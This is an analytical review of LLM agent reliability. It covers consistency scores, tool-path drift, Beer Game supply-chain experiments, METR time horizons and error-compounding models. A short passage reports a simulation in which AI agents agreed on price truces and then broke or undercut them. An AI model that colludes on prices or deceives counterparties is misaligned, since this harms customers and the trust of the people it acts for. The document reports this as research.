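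Safety violations have become rarer, based on GPT-4o's review of the run records, and the most common are wrong charges and refunds. The Princeton team leaves safety out of its overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It treats safety as a hard constraint instead, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline. The figures in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrate why. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its safety score is 0.96. Including safety as a fourth component would raise its overall score from 0.885 to 0.905.

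### Departures from the usual solution path

Rabanser and colleagues measure how often agents are inconsistent, but not what goes wrong in the runs that fail. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for differences between successful and failed runs in records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Comparing runs within each mixed pair holds the model and the task constant.

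For each task, Lee defines a canonical set C of the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If a run uses the set of tools R, its adherence is

|R ∩ C| / |R ∪ C|

which is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run that uses all five canonical tools and one other scores 5/6, or 0.83.

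Successful runs scored on average 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero during the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concludes that capable agents fail because they gradually drift from the usual path, with each departure making another more likely.

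The association between adherence and success seems solid, since it held under different definitions of the canonical set and after adjusting for run length. Its causal direction is less certain. An agent that is already failing may try unusual tools because the usual ones have not worked, which would also make the gap appear late. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both low adherence and failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the path. The gap is also small, and the successful runs had the higher adherence in only 59.8% of the mixed pairs. Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tested this.

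### Whether greater capability will remove unreliability

One argument holds that unreliability is only a symptom of limited ability and that better models will fix it, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy would make a model consistent, but reply that current models are far from it and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

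Their own data support the objection more than their summary suggests. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. The four most accurate agents, with success rates from 75% to 80%, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Part of the link between accuracy and consistency comes from the consistency formula. With enough runs, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores 0.81, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. But an operator still benefits from the greater consistency.

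Based on Lee's counts for Toolathlon, about 85% of the failed runs in complete sets of three came from model-task pairs that failed all three times. More capable models might avoid most of these failures, but three runs are too few to prove that a model can't do a task.

Overall reliability on the dashboard is only about 0.026 higher for every ten additional points of accuracy. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

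Results for single agents show which failures disappear first. Accuracy on τ-bench is 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-5.5. The first two figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper's protocol calls for five runs per task, but the published scores for these agents are consistent with three and impossible with five. If each task was run three times, we can use accuracy and outcome consistency to calculate how many of the 26 tasks had mixed outcomes and, within a narrow range, how many always succeeded or always failed.

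| Agent | Always succeeded | Mixed | Always failed | Share of failed runs that fell on mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 | 13–23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 | 44–63% |

The tasks that always failed nearly vanished, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. With so few tasks, that decline could be chance, and three agents are too few to show a trend. Still, the pattern suggests why better models can feel unreliable even as they fail less often. An operator can keep an agent away from a task it always fails, but a task with mixed results may look safe after one successful trial. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

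## Repeated runs of a supply chain managed by LLM agents

Long and colleagues ran the same Beer Game repeatedly and compared the costs and orders to find out how much a chain of LLM agents varies when nobody checks its orders.

### Design of the experiment

The same LLM acts as the agent at all four stages. Every week a program fills in a prompt with the agent's stock, backlog, incoming order, last order placed and last delivery received. The prompt also states the costs and delivery times. The agent replies in a fixed format with the number of cases to order.

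The agents played 20-week games when their average costs were compared with those of student teams. They played 25-week games in the reliability tests because differences between runs grow as a game goes on. Customer demand followed the standard pattern, rising once from 4 to 8 cases, and each set-up had 30 runs with the same prompts.

The prompt template has an optional field for beer in transit. When that field is empty, the prompt shows only the last order and the last delivery. Delivery takes three weeks, so these are not enough to work out what is in transit. Long and colleagues attribute some of the over-ordering to agents neglecting this stock, but missing information could also explain part of it. However, they report that supplying such data helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

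Some models could not play properly at all. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

### Costs over 30 runs

The table below lists total costs in the 25-week games for agents without extra training or limits on their orders. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost | Highest cost ÷ mean | Share of the worst run in the cost of all 30 |
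|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 | 2.2 | 7.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 | 2.2 | 7.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 | 1.8 | 6.0% |

With 30 runs, the standard error of GPT-5 mini's mean cost is about 320, so these data do not show whether its mean cost differs from Llama 4 Maverick's. The mean cost for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, is clearly lower than for either of them.

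Even Qwen's result is poor for such a simple task. Suppose that every stage starts with 12 cases, as in Sterman's version, that delivery times match the sample prompt, and that each player orders whatever its own customer has just ordered. When demand rises, each stage's stock falls from 12 to zero over three weeks and stays there, with no backlog. The whole 25-week game costs 156, about a tenth of Qwen's average. Because this rule leaves no stock, another rise in demand would cause a lasting shortage at every stage, as would one extra week of delay even in the standard game. Still, the comparison shows how much of the agents' cost comes from their own ordering.

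The 20-week results show why the coefficient of variation should be read alongside the mean. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had a mean cost of $7,093 and a coefficient of 13%, while GPT-5 mini had a mean of $2,142 and a coefficient of 42%. Their standard deviations were almost the same, at $891 and $906, so GPT-4o mini's coefficient was lower almost entirely because its mean cost was higher. A firm that chose between the two by the coefficient alone would pick GPT-4o mini and pay about three times as much on average.

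Costs rose steeply towards the end of the longer games. GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 83% higher over 25 weeks than over 20, although the game was only 25% longer, and its standard deviation roughly doubled, to about 1,770. A few extra weeks can therefore change how risky a system appears.

### Whether the worst run dominates

Rare runs do not account for most of the loss in these data. Long and colleagues warn of "large tail costs", and a run that costs more than twice the average does matter to the firm that pays for it. But GPT-5 mini's worst run makes up only 7.3% of the total cost of its 30 runs, compared with 3.3% if every run had cost the same, and leaving it out lowers the mean by only 4%. A single failure of the invented System B, which loses 10,090 instead of the usual 90, would make up 79% of the cost of 30 runs.

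Another check is to measure how far the worst run lies from the others. GPT-5 mini's worst run is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of 30, the maximum possible distance is 5.3 standard deviations, which occurs when all the other runs cost exactly the same.

The figures look like those of a moderately skewed distribution. If GPT-5 mini's costs were lognormal (meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve), with the mean and coefficient of variation in the table, the highest cost in a typical set of 30 runs would be about 8,400, close to the observed 8,644. The worst 1% of runs would account for about 3% of all costs. Other distributions would also fit, and they could have much worse tails, since a set of 30 runs would more often than not miss a disaster that occurs in 2% of runs.

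The baseline results show that identical conditions can produce very unequal costs, but they give little support to the stronger claim that a few extreme runs cause most of the expected loss.

### The definition of agent bullwhip

In an earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues told managers that systems using advanced models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The later paper expands on that article and examines whether the agents do well in every run. It introduces two ratios to describe the instability it found.

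Let q(k, t) be the order that stage k places in week t, with the retailer as stage 1 and the factory as stage 4. Varᵣ is the variance of that order across runs. The first ratio compares neighbouring stages in the same week:

Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ[q(k, t)] / Varᵣ[q(k − 1, t)]

The second compares consecutive weeks at the same stage:

Φₖ(t) = Varᵣ[q(k, t + 1)] / Varᵣ[q(k, t)]

Agent bullwhip occurs when decision instability grows in either direction, meaning that Ψ or Φ exceeds 1. Ψ is undefined for the retailer because customer demand is the same in every run, so its variance across runs is zero.

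In an invented example with five runs, the retailer orders 8, 8, 8, 9 and 7 cases in week 15, with a variance of 0.4, while the wholesaler orders 8, 6, 8, 12 and 6, with a variance of 4.8. Ψ is therefore 12. If the wholesaler orders 8, 4, 8, 16 and 4 a week later, its variance rises to 19.2 and Φ is 4. The wholesaler's average order is 8 in both weeks, so a chart of averages would show nothing unusual.

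A single ratio above 1 is weak evidence. If two independent sets of 30 orders come from the same normal distribution, the ratio of their variances will fall outside the range of about 0.5 to 2.1 one time in twenty. A steady rise over several stages or weeks is much better evidence.

Long and colleagues show such a rise for Qwen-3 4B, the most consistent of the three models by total cost. Across all weeks, the retailer's orders vary little from run to run, the wholesaler's vary substantially more, and the distributor's and factory's vary most. In week 15, the spread is barely visible at the retailer and widens at every step upstream. The spread at a given stage also grows over time, most visibly at the distributor, because early orders change the situations that later orders respond to. The paper also proves that this kind of growth occurs in a simplified chain.

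### What identical demand isolates

Orders can vary because customers behave differently or because agents do. Averaged over all possible demand paths, the variance of an order splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand paths + average variance of the order within a demand path

When every run has the same demand path, the first part is zero and the whole spread is decision noise.

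In the standard demand path, demand still rises once, in week 5. Some agents may read the rise as the start of a trend and others as a single step, and their different reactions add to the spread. Constant demand makes the test stricter. If customers always buy 4 cases and the chain starts in balance, every player can order 4 cases each week for the whole game, so any other order must be caused by an agent.

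Neither version isolates the noise in a single decision. By week 15 the 30 chains hold different amounts of stock and backlog, so a sensible agent should order different amounts. If a wholesaler made one odd order in week 3 and every agent followed a fixed rule from then on, orders could still differ between runs for many weeks. Long and colleagues take the growing variance as a sign that the system becomes "less reliable in how it interprets and responds to the same operational state". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the states are no longer the same. One could test the claim by giving the agent the week 15 figures from one run 30 times. If its answers varied no more than in week 1, the growth in variance would come entirely from the differences in stock and backlog between chains.

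### The comparison with student teams

The human results come from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played the game in classes in 2024 and 2025. The eleven retained teams had a mean cost of 3,207 after 20 weeks, compared with 2,142 for GPT-5 mini, which Long and colleagues report as a 33% reduction.

The difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. It also depends on which average we use. The median human team spent 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's mean. Four teams with costs between about 4,700 and 8,800 raise the human mean. After 25 weeks, four of the six retained teams were also below GPT-5 mini's mean of 3,927.

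A twelfth human team had a cost of 208,920, which Long and colleagues exclude as an anomaly. Including it would raise the human mean from 3,207 to about 20,350, and GPT-5 mini's advantage from 33% to 89%. That team accounts for 86% of the cost of all twelve, so the paper's clearest example of a dominant tail event comes from humans.

The 25-week results exclude a second value, 79,878.50. The same row of the table gives 6,258.50 for 20 weeks, which the 20-week average includes. If the row records one team's running total, as the layout suggests, that team's costs were not unusual for a struggling team at week 20, then grew almost thirteenfold in five weeks. The other six teams' costs grew by factors of 1.6 to 3.1.

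A student may have typed too many digits or placed an absurd order for fun. An experimenter comparing judgement has good reason to exclude such a result, but a firm would have to pay for the mistake whatever its cause. The exclusions therefore matter more than usual in a study of tail risk.

The eleven student teams have a coefficient of variation of about 93%, twice that of GPT-5 mini. This spread doesn't measure human decision noise, because each team had different people and played once, whereas the agents' figure comes from one team that played 30 times. Professional planners, who know the beer game's lesson and have software to help them, would be a harder benchmark than either the students or the agents.

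### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Long and colleagues report an average cost of 6,739 for the human teams over 25 weeks, but the six retained results average 6,239, so the published number probably has one wrong digit. Correcting it reduces GPT-5 mini's advantage over the human teams from 42% to 37%.

The paper's largest claimed saving, up to 80% relative to human teams, comes from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which its main comparison does not discuss. This model incurred a cost of 652 with a budget limit and shared demand data, while the largest saving in the main comparison is 67%. Even without any help, its cost was only 728, about a third of GPT-5 mini's. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to choose models for their reasoning ability, because a model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to reason better than GPT-5 mini. It may simply order closer to what it receives.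 The reliability tests use a different model, Qwen-3 4B, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini have the same default cost, 7,093, which may be a copying error. The delivery times are also unclear. The 20-week table lists them as "2-2-2", but the sample prompt gives one week for orders and two for shipping.

In the 20-week table, rewording the objective to ask for a low weighted average of backlog and holding costs raised GPT-5 mini's mean from 2,142 to 2,620 and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 2,080 to 1,758, although the text calls the effect of rewording "negligible" for more advanced models. The rise for GPT-5 mini would matter a great deal to a firm, and it is about twice its standard error if the reworded runs vary as much as the original ones.

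These problems make small differences between models or set-ups hard to trust, but none of them undermines the finding that costs vary widely between identical runs.

### Other tests of LLM agents in inventory games

Other experiments confirm that LLM agents can produce the bullwhip effect, though their orders may vary less than humans' do. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) put teams of identical LLM agents in a supply chain where they could see demand. Order variance increased along the chain, contrary to the researchers' expectation, and a sign test, which counts how often variance rises and how often it falls, was significant across 96 comparisons (p < 0.001). GPT configurations showed variance increases of 74.2% and 74.3%. If variance grows this much at each stage, it compounds to a factor of 5.3 from retailer to factory, close to the 5.5 in Sterman's human teams. If the reported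 increase covers the whole chain, the amplification is far weaker.

The LLM teams' orders nevertheless had much lower variance than those in earlier human studies. This is compatible with Long and colleagues' results, because a chain can enlarge disturbances at every stage and still have modest swings if the first disturbance is small.

Researchers also use LLMs to simulate human players. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats the Beer Game experiment of Croson and Donohue with LLMs in place of people. It runs 11 groups for 48 weeks in each of two treatments, one where players can see inventory information from the whole chain and one where they cannot. As the title indicates, a simulation can match the effect of a treatment without matching the distribution of behaviour. Estimating how often human teams fail badly requires the distribution, so simulated students would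 be a poor substitute for the small and uneven Georgia Tech sample.

Firms already have software that places orders, so it is a useful comparison alongside students. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares an LLM that makes all the decisions with a standard method from operations research, which estimates demand from data and applies a well-known ordering rule. It also tests combinations of the two and includes a classroom experiment with 69 participants. One reason to combine them is that a formula can do badly when demand or supply conditions change, while an LLM can use a product description or a calendar. Another is that the formula gives the same order whenever it receives the same data, which Long and colleagues' agents fail to do.

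The three models in the 25-week table date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) includes the Beer Game among its examples and also has LLM agents set prices against each other. In the first round of one pricing game, an agent chose a price of 70 to test demand and sold nothing, while its rival charged 40, sold all 60 units and earned 1,200. More recent models can still lose all sales of a product to a cheaper rival. According to Libero.it's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale?*, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water, the others agreed, and it then charged $2.14. Claude's water sales fell to zero overnight.

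Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Unlike in the Beer Game, the agents in this simulation compete for customers and can gain from each other's losses. A rival's price cut is deliberate, so the sales lost to it are not evidence of decision noise. The balances are averages over only six sessions, far too few to reveal a rare failure.

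## How small decision errors grow over stages and time

A long run can fail because it contains many chances to make a fatal mistake. Small deviations can also grow as they pass from stage to stage, even if none of them would count as a mistake. If a few deviations grow far more than the others, a handful of runs may account for most of the loss. The phrase "compounding error" covers all three mechanisms, but the math differs for each, and the evidence that they affect LLM agents is much stronger for some than for others.

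### Chances of failure that accumulate

Suppose that a task has n steps and that one wrong step ruins it. If pᵢ is the probability of getting step i right after getting all the earlier ones right, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and if every step has the same probability p, this becomes pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. The formula assumes that the agent cannot repair an error, and that the risk stays the same throughout a task and from one task to another.

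In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that this simple model explains results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success falls to one half.

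Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life. This half-life is the same as its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that has completed one half-life of work has an even chance of completing another, because its risk of failure doesn't depend on how much it has already done. One rationale for assuming a constant risk, given in Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps, each of which can end the attempt.

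### Time horizons at different success rates

Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore succeed on 80% of 19-minute tasks, which is easy to check.

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most 0.19. This model alone would be weak evidence, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but its ratio is close to the average. In METR's curve, the odds of failure grow by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes that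 factor e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% requires cutting the odds of failure to a quarter, which takes about 2.3 halvings of the task length. An average agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 0.20 of its 50% horizon.

The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success on METR's average curve |
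|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones. For this reason, Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He now prefers a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/τ)^s), where τ sets the time scale and s sets the shape. The risk per minute is constant if s is 1, falls during the task if s is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Another researcher's fits to METR's data gave values of s clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for humans.

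The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is one twentieth as long as under METR's curve. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Ord concludes that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, but differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk, and that the risk never changes within a task. The agent completes 63% of 10-step tasks. If all tasks carried the same risk, it would complete 0.63⁵, or about 10%, of 50-step tasks. Instead it completes 31%, nearly all of them of the easier kind. The average risk per step falls in longer tasks because the agent has already failed most of the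 hard ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that more data of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity. A mixture of tasks with constant risks can exactly reproduce a curve of METR's type if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Tasks with rising risks can also reproduce it exactly, given suitable differences in difficulty. METR's average curve is compatible with every s from about 0.87 upwards. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant risk, yet a Weibull fit to the whole set gave s = 0.53, lower than the values that persuaded Ord.

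Repeated runs of the same task can help. If a task with constant risk succeeds with probability p, two runs both succeed with probability p², which is also the chance of completing one task twice as long. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so averaging over tasks does not spoil it. If the risk rises during a task, one task of double length is harder than two of the original length, and if the risk falls, it is easier. For Weibull tasks the relation is exact, because

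[exp(−(t/τ)^s)]² = exp(−(2^(1/s) × t/τ)^s)

so two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2^(1/s) × t. If s = 2, for example, they are as likely as one success on a task 1.41 times as long.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. None of the main analyses showed a falling risk in any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. Zhao could make this comparison for five strong models in the newer release, and the results pointed to a rising risk for three of them. This evidence is fragile, because none of the ten strong models in the newer release showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed human workers rather than estimated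 the time.

Even a solid result would leave two explanations open. Agents may become more error-prone as they work, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, but METR's data include no such experiment.

### Direct tests of the product rule

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the pⁿ formula on chains of known length. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for programmers who connect software services. They generated simulated services and gave 19 models single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks from the same service. In a typical subtask, an agent finds that its login has expired and must renew it to fetch a reading.

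The models passed 92.9% of single subtasks. Wan and colleagues multiplied the subtask pass rates, separately for each model and world, and predicted success on 41.4% of 20-subtask chains. The models actually passed 74.4% of these chains, or 60.9% if we include two worlds in which no model completed the full chain.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final result and certain earlier results are right, so an agent can skip or fail some subtasks without penalty. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 calls to the service, fewer than one per subtask. The test therefore doesn't show that agents can perform 20 steps in a row more reliably than pⁿ predicts.

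Failures were spread unevenly across worlds. Of the 219 failed runs in the nine worlds behind the 74.4% average pass rate, 169 came from two worlds, where the pass rates were 4.2% and 17.9%. In the other seven, the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, almost the same rate as for a single subtask. In most of these failures, the agent had brought the service to the correct final state but then returned an answer with a wrong or missing value. An operator who used the average to predict success in a new world would probably be too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

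The product rule can also be too generous. Hou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat one simple operation N times and counted an output as correct only if the whole sequence was right. Accuracy fell faster than any constant error rate would allow, and Hou rejected independent errors for every model and task in the study. The formula that described the results was

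accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

where β is the initial error rate and α, when it is above 1, makes errors more likely as the sequence gets longer. In an invented case with β = 0.001 and α = 1.02, accuracy is 88% at 50 repetitions, 49% at 100 and 6% at 150. With a constant error rate (α = 1) it would still be 86% at 150. A test that stopped at 50 would give little warning of the collapse.

Differences between the two experiments probably explain their opposite results. Hou's sequences contain only one kind of step and a single error spoils them, while Wan and colleagues' agents can retry a failed call.

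### Recovery and self-reinforcing errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models what happens when an agent can repair its mistakes. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run may become clean again, with probability r, or fail. The paper's illustration sets q at 0.03 and gives a contaminated run a 0.05 probability of failing at each step. With these values, an agent that never repairs anything has an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. The chance rises to 44% if r is 0.1 and to 77% if r is 0.5.

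In this model, preventing errors improves long-run survival about as well as recovery does, although the paper concludes that survival depends mainly on recovery. When r is 0.1, doubling it raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 44% to 59%, while halving q raises that chance to 64%. Recovery may still be the better target if agents are unusually bad at it. The paper cites TRAVERSE, an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

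An error may also make the next one more likely. Lee found that after an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. If the effect depends only on the previous call, it fades quickly, to about 5 points (0.227²) two calls later and about 1 point three calls later. One unusual call would then lead to only about 0.3 more in total. The gradual drift that Lee describes would need a longer-lasting cause, such as a file that the agent has left in the wrong state.

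### Variance that grows from stage to stage

In a supply chain, an order may be wrong by one case or by thirty, so counting successes and failures leaves out much of what matters. Long and colleagues analyse a simplified chain in which every stage follows an order-up-to rule with a random error. Each week, a stage does three things:

- It updates its forecast to b × (last order received) + (1 − b) × (old forecast).
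- It sets a target of a × (forecast) + e.
- It orders the difference between the target and its stock position, which is stock on hand and on order, less backlog.

The smoothing weight b, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest order. The multiplier a is usually the delivery time in weeks plus one. The decision shock e stands for anything that makes the agent choose a different target when given the same information, such as interpreting the same figures differently in another run.

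Placing the order brings the stock position up to the target. The stage's customer then orders an amount u, which lowers the position by u. The next order has to replace u and make up for any change in the target:

next order = u + a × (change in forecast) + (new e − old e)

Suppose a = 3 and b = 0.2, and the customer orders one case more than normal for a single week. The stage replaces that case and also raises its forecast by 0.2 and its target by 0.6, so it orders 1.6 cases more than normal. As the forecast returns to normal, the stage orders 0.12 cases less than normal the next week, then 0.096 less, and so on. Its orders eventually add up to exactly one extra case, but they vary much more from week to week than the customer's.

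To find the effect on variance, we add the squares of these responses: 1.6² + 0.12² + 0.096² + … = 2.6. If incoming orders vary independently from week to week, outgoing orders have 2.6 times their variance. The general formula for this gain is

G = 1 + 2ab + 2a²b²/(2 − b)

which is above 1 whenever a and b are positive. A stage that based its forecast entirely on the last order (b = 1) would have a gain of 25.

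Each stage also adds noise of its own. A shock of one case raises this week's order by one and lowers next week's by one, so independent shocks with variance σ² give the orders a variance of 2σ². The next stage amplifies this noise and adds its own 2σ². Long and colleagues' decision-bullwhip theorem states that, with equal shocks at every stage and identical customer demand in every run, the variance of orders at stage m is at least

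2σ² × (1 + G + G² + … + G^(m−1))

For G = 2.6, the variance at the fourth stage is at least 2 × (1 + 2.6 + 6.76 + 17.58) = 55.9 times that of one decision shock. The exact values are slightly higher because each stage amplifies quick alternations between high and low orders by more than G.

| Stage | Lower limit on variance, in σ² | Exact variance, in σ² | Standard deviation if σ is one case |
|---|---|---|---|
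| Retailer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 cases |
| Wholesaler | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.7 cases |
| Distributor | 20.7 | 22.8 | 4.8 cases |
| Factory | 55.9 | 64.9 | 8.1 cases |

About 65% of the variance in the factory's orders comes from the retailer's shocks and only 3% from the factory's own. A firm that looked for the cause at the factory, where orders vary most, would miss the main source.

More cautious forecasting would help only up to a point. As b approaches zero, G approaches 1 and the stages stop amplifying one another's noise, but their own shocks still add up to about 8σ² at the factory. Long and colleagues point out that decision noise could then matter more than fluctuations in customer demand, which the chain would hardly amplify.

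### What the theorem assumes

The calculation assumes that decision shocks are independent from week to week and between stages, which may not hold for LLM agents. If an agent tends to repeat a misjudgement during a run, its target is wrong by a similar amount each week and its orders change less. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive shocks, the variance a stage adds to its own orders falls from 2σ² to 0.2σ², and the theorem's lower limit no longer applies. Independence between stages is doubtful when all four agents run on the same LLM.

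The model also allows negative orders, as if a stage could send surplus beer back. This is harmless for a retailer whose orders average 8 cases with a standard deviation of 1.4. But the factory in the table has a standard deviation of 8.1, and with normally distributed shocks it would place a negative order in about one week in six. A real factory could not order less than zero and would have to keep the surplus, so the formula is least realistic where it predicts the largest swings.

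Long and colleagues present the model as a way to separate two sources of variation, and they do not claim that LLMs follow its ordering rule. Stability theory covers the conditions under which disturbances shrink along a chain.

A companion result to the theorem shows that if the chain starts without errors, the variance at a given stage never falls from one week to the next. But in this model the growth soon levels off. With a = 3 and b = 0.2, the variance at the factory reaches more than 99% of its final value by the fifth week. That doesn't match the experiments well, since the standard deviation of Llama 4 Maverick's total costs was about 960 over 20 weeks and 2,103 over 25. The linear model may explain why noise increases up the chain, but something else probably keeps increasing it late in the game.

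### Random gains and heavy tails

A large variance does not make a distribution heavy-tailed. In the linear model, every order is a weighted sum of past shocks, so normally distributed shocks produce normally distributed orders. With σ equal to one case, the factory would order 40 or more cases above its average only about once in three million weeks. Adding stages would raise the standard deviation, but the orders would still be normally distributed. More generally, if the shocks have light tails, the output of a stable linear system with fixed gains does too.

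One way to get heavy tails is to start with heavy-tailed shocks, for example if an agent occasionally adds a zero to its order. The chain then passes the extreme order along and may enlarge it. But heavy tails can also develop from small, well-behaved shocks if the gain itself is random. Let X be the deviation from normal, A a random gain and B a fresh shock:

next X = A × X + B

Suppose the gain A is 2 with probability 0.2 and ½ with probability 0.8, and the shock B has mean zero and variance σ². The average gain is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.8, so the expected size of an existing deviation shrinks by 20% at each step. The variance, however, depends on the average of A², which is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1. At every step, the old variance carries over in full and the new shock adds σ², so the long-run variance is infinite. If the gain were always 0.8, the variance would settle at about 2.8σ².

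The reason is that an unlucky sequence can double a deviation many times before it fades. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance that a deviation ever reaches n doublings above its starting size is (0.2/0.8)ⁿ, or 1/4ⁿ. A deviation of one case has a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing to 32 cases, which takes five net doublings. In general, the chance of growing by a factor of x falls only as 1/x².

Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that equations of this kind typically produce power-law tails, and Charles Goldie extended the theory in 1991 to a wider class of random equations. If deviations typically shrink, meaning the average of log A is negative, and some positive k makes the average of Aᵏ equal to 1, then the long-run probability of a deviation above x falls like x⁻ᵏ, as in the Pareto distribution. One of the theorem's further technical conditions fails here because every gain is a power of two,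 so the tail fluctuates around the 1/x² curve instead of settling on it.

Small changes in the chance of a doubling have a large effect on the tail. In each row below, the gain is either 2 or ½.

| Chance of doubling | Average gain | k | Chance that a deviation ever grows 32-fold | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 1 in 59,049 | finite variance |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,024 | infinite variance |
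| 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.6 | 1 in 243 | infinite variance |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 in 32 | infinite mean size |

Real orders are finite, and a 25-week game ends long before the tail fully develops. In the second row, the variance after 25 steps is 25σ², nine times the variance with a constant gain of 0.8. A limit on stock, cash or order size would cut off the tail at some point, but the tail could remain heavy up to that limit.

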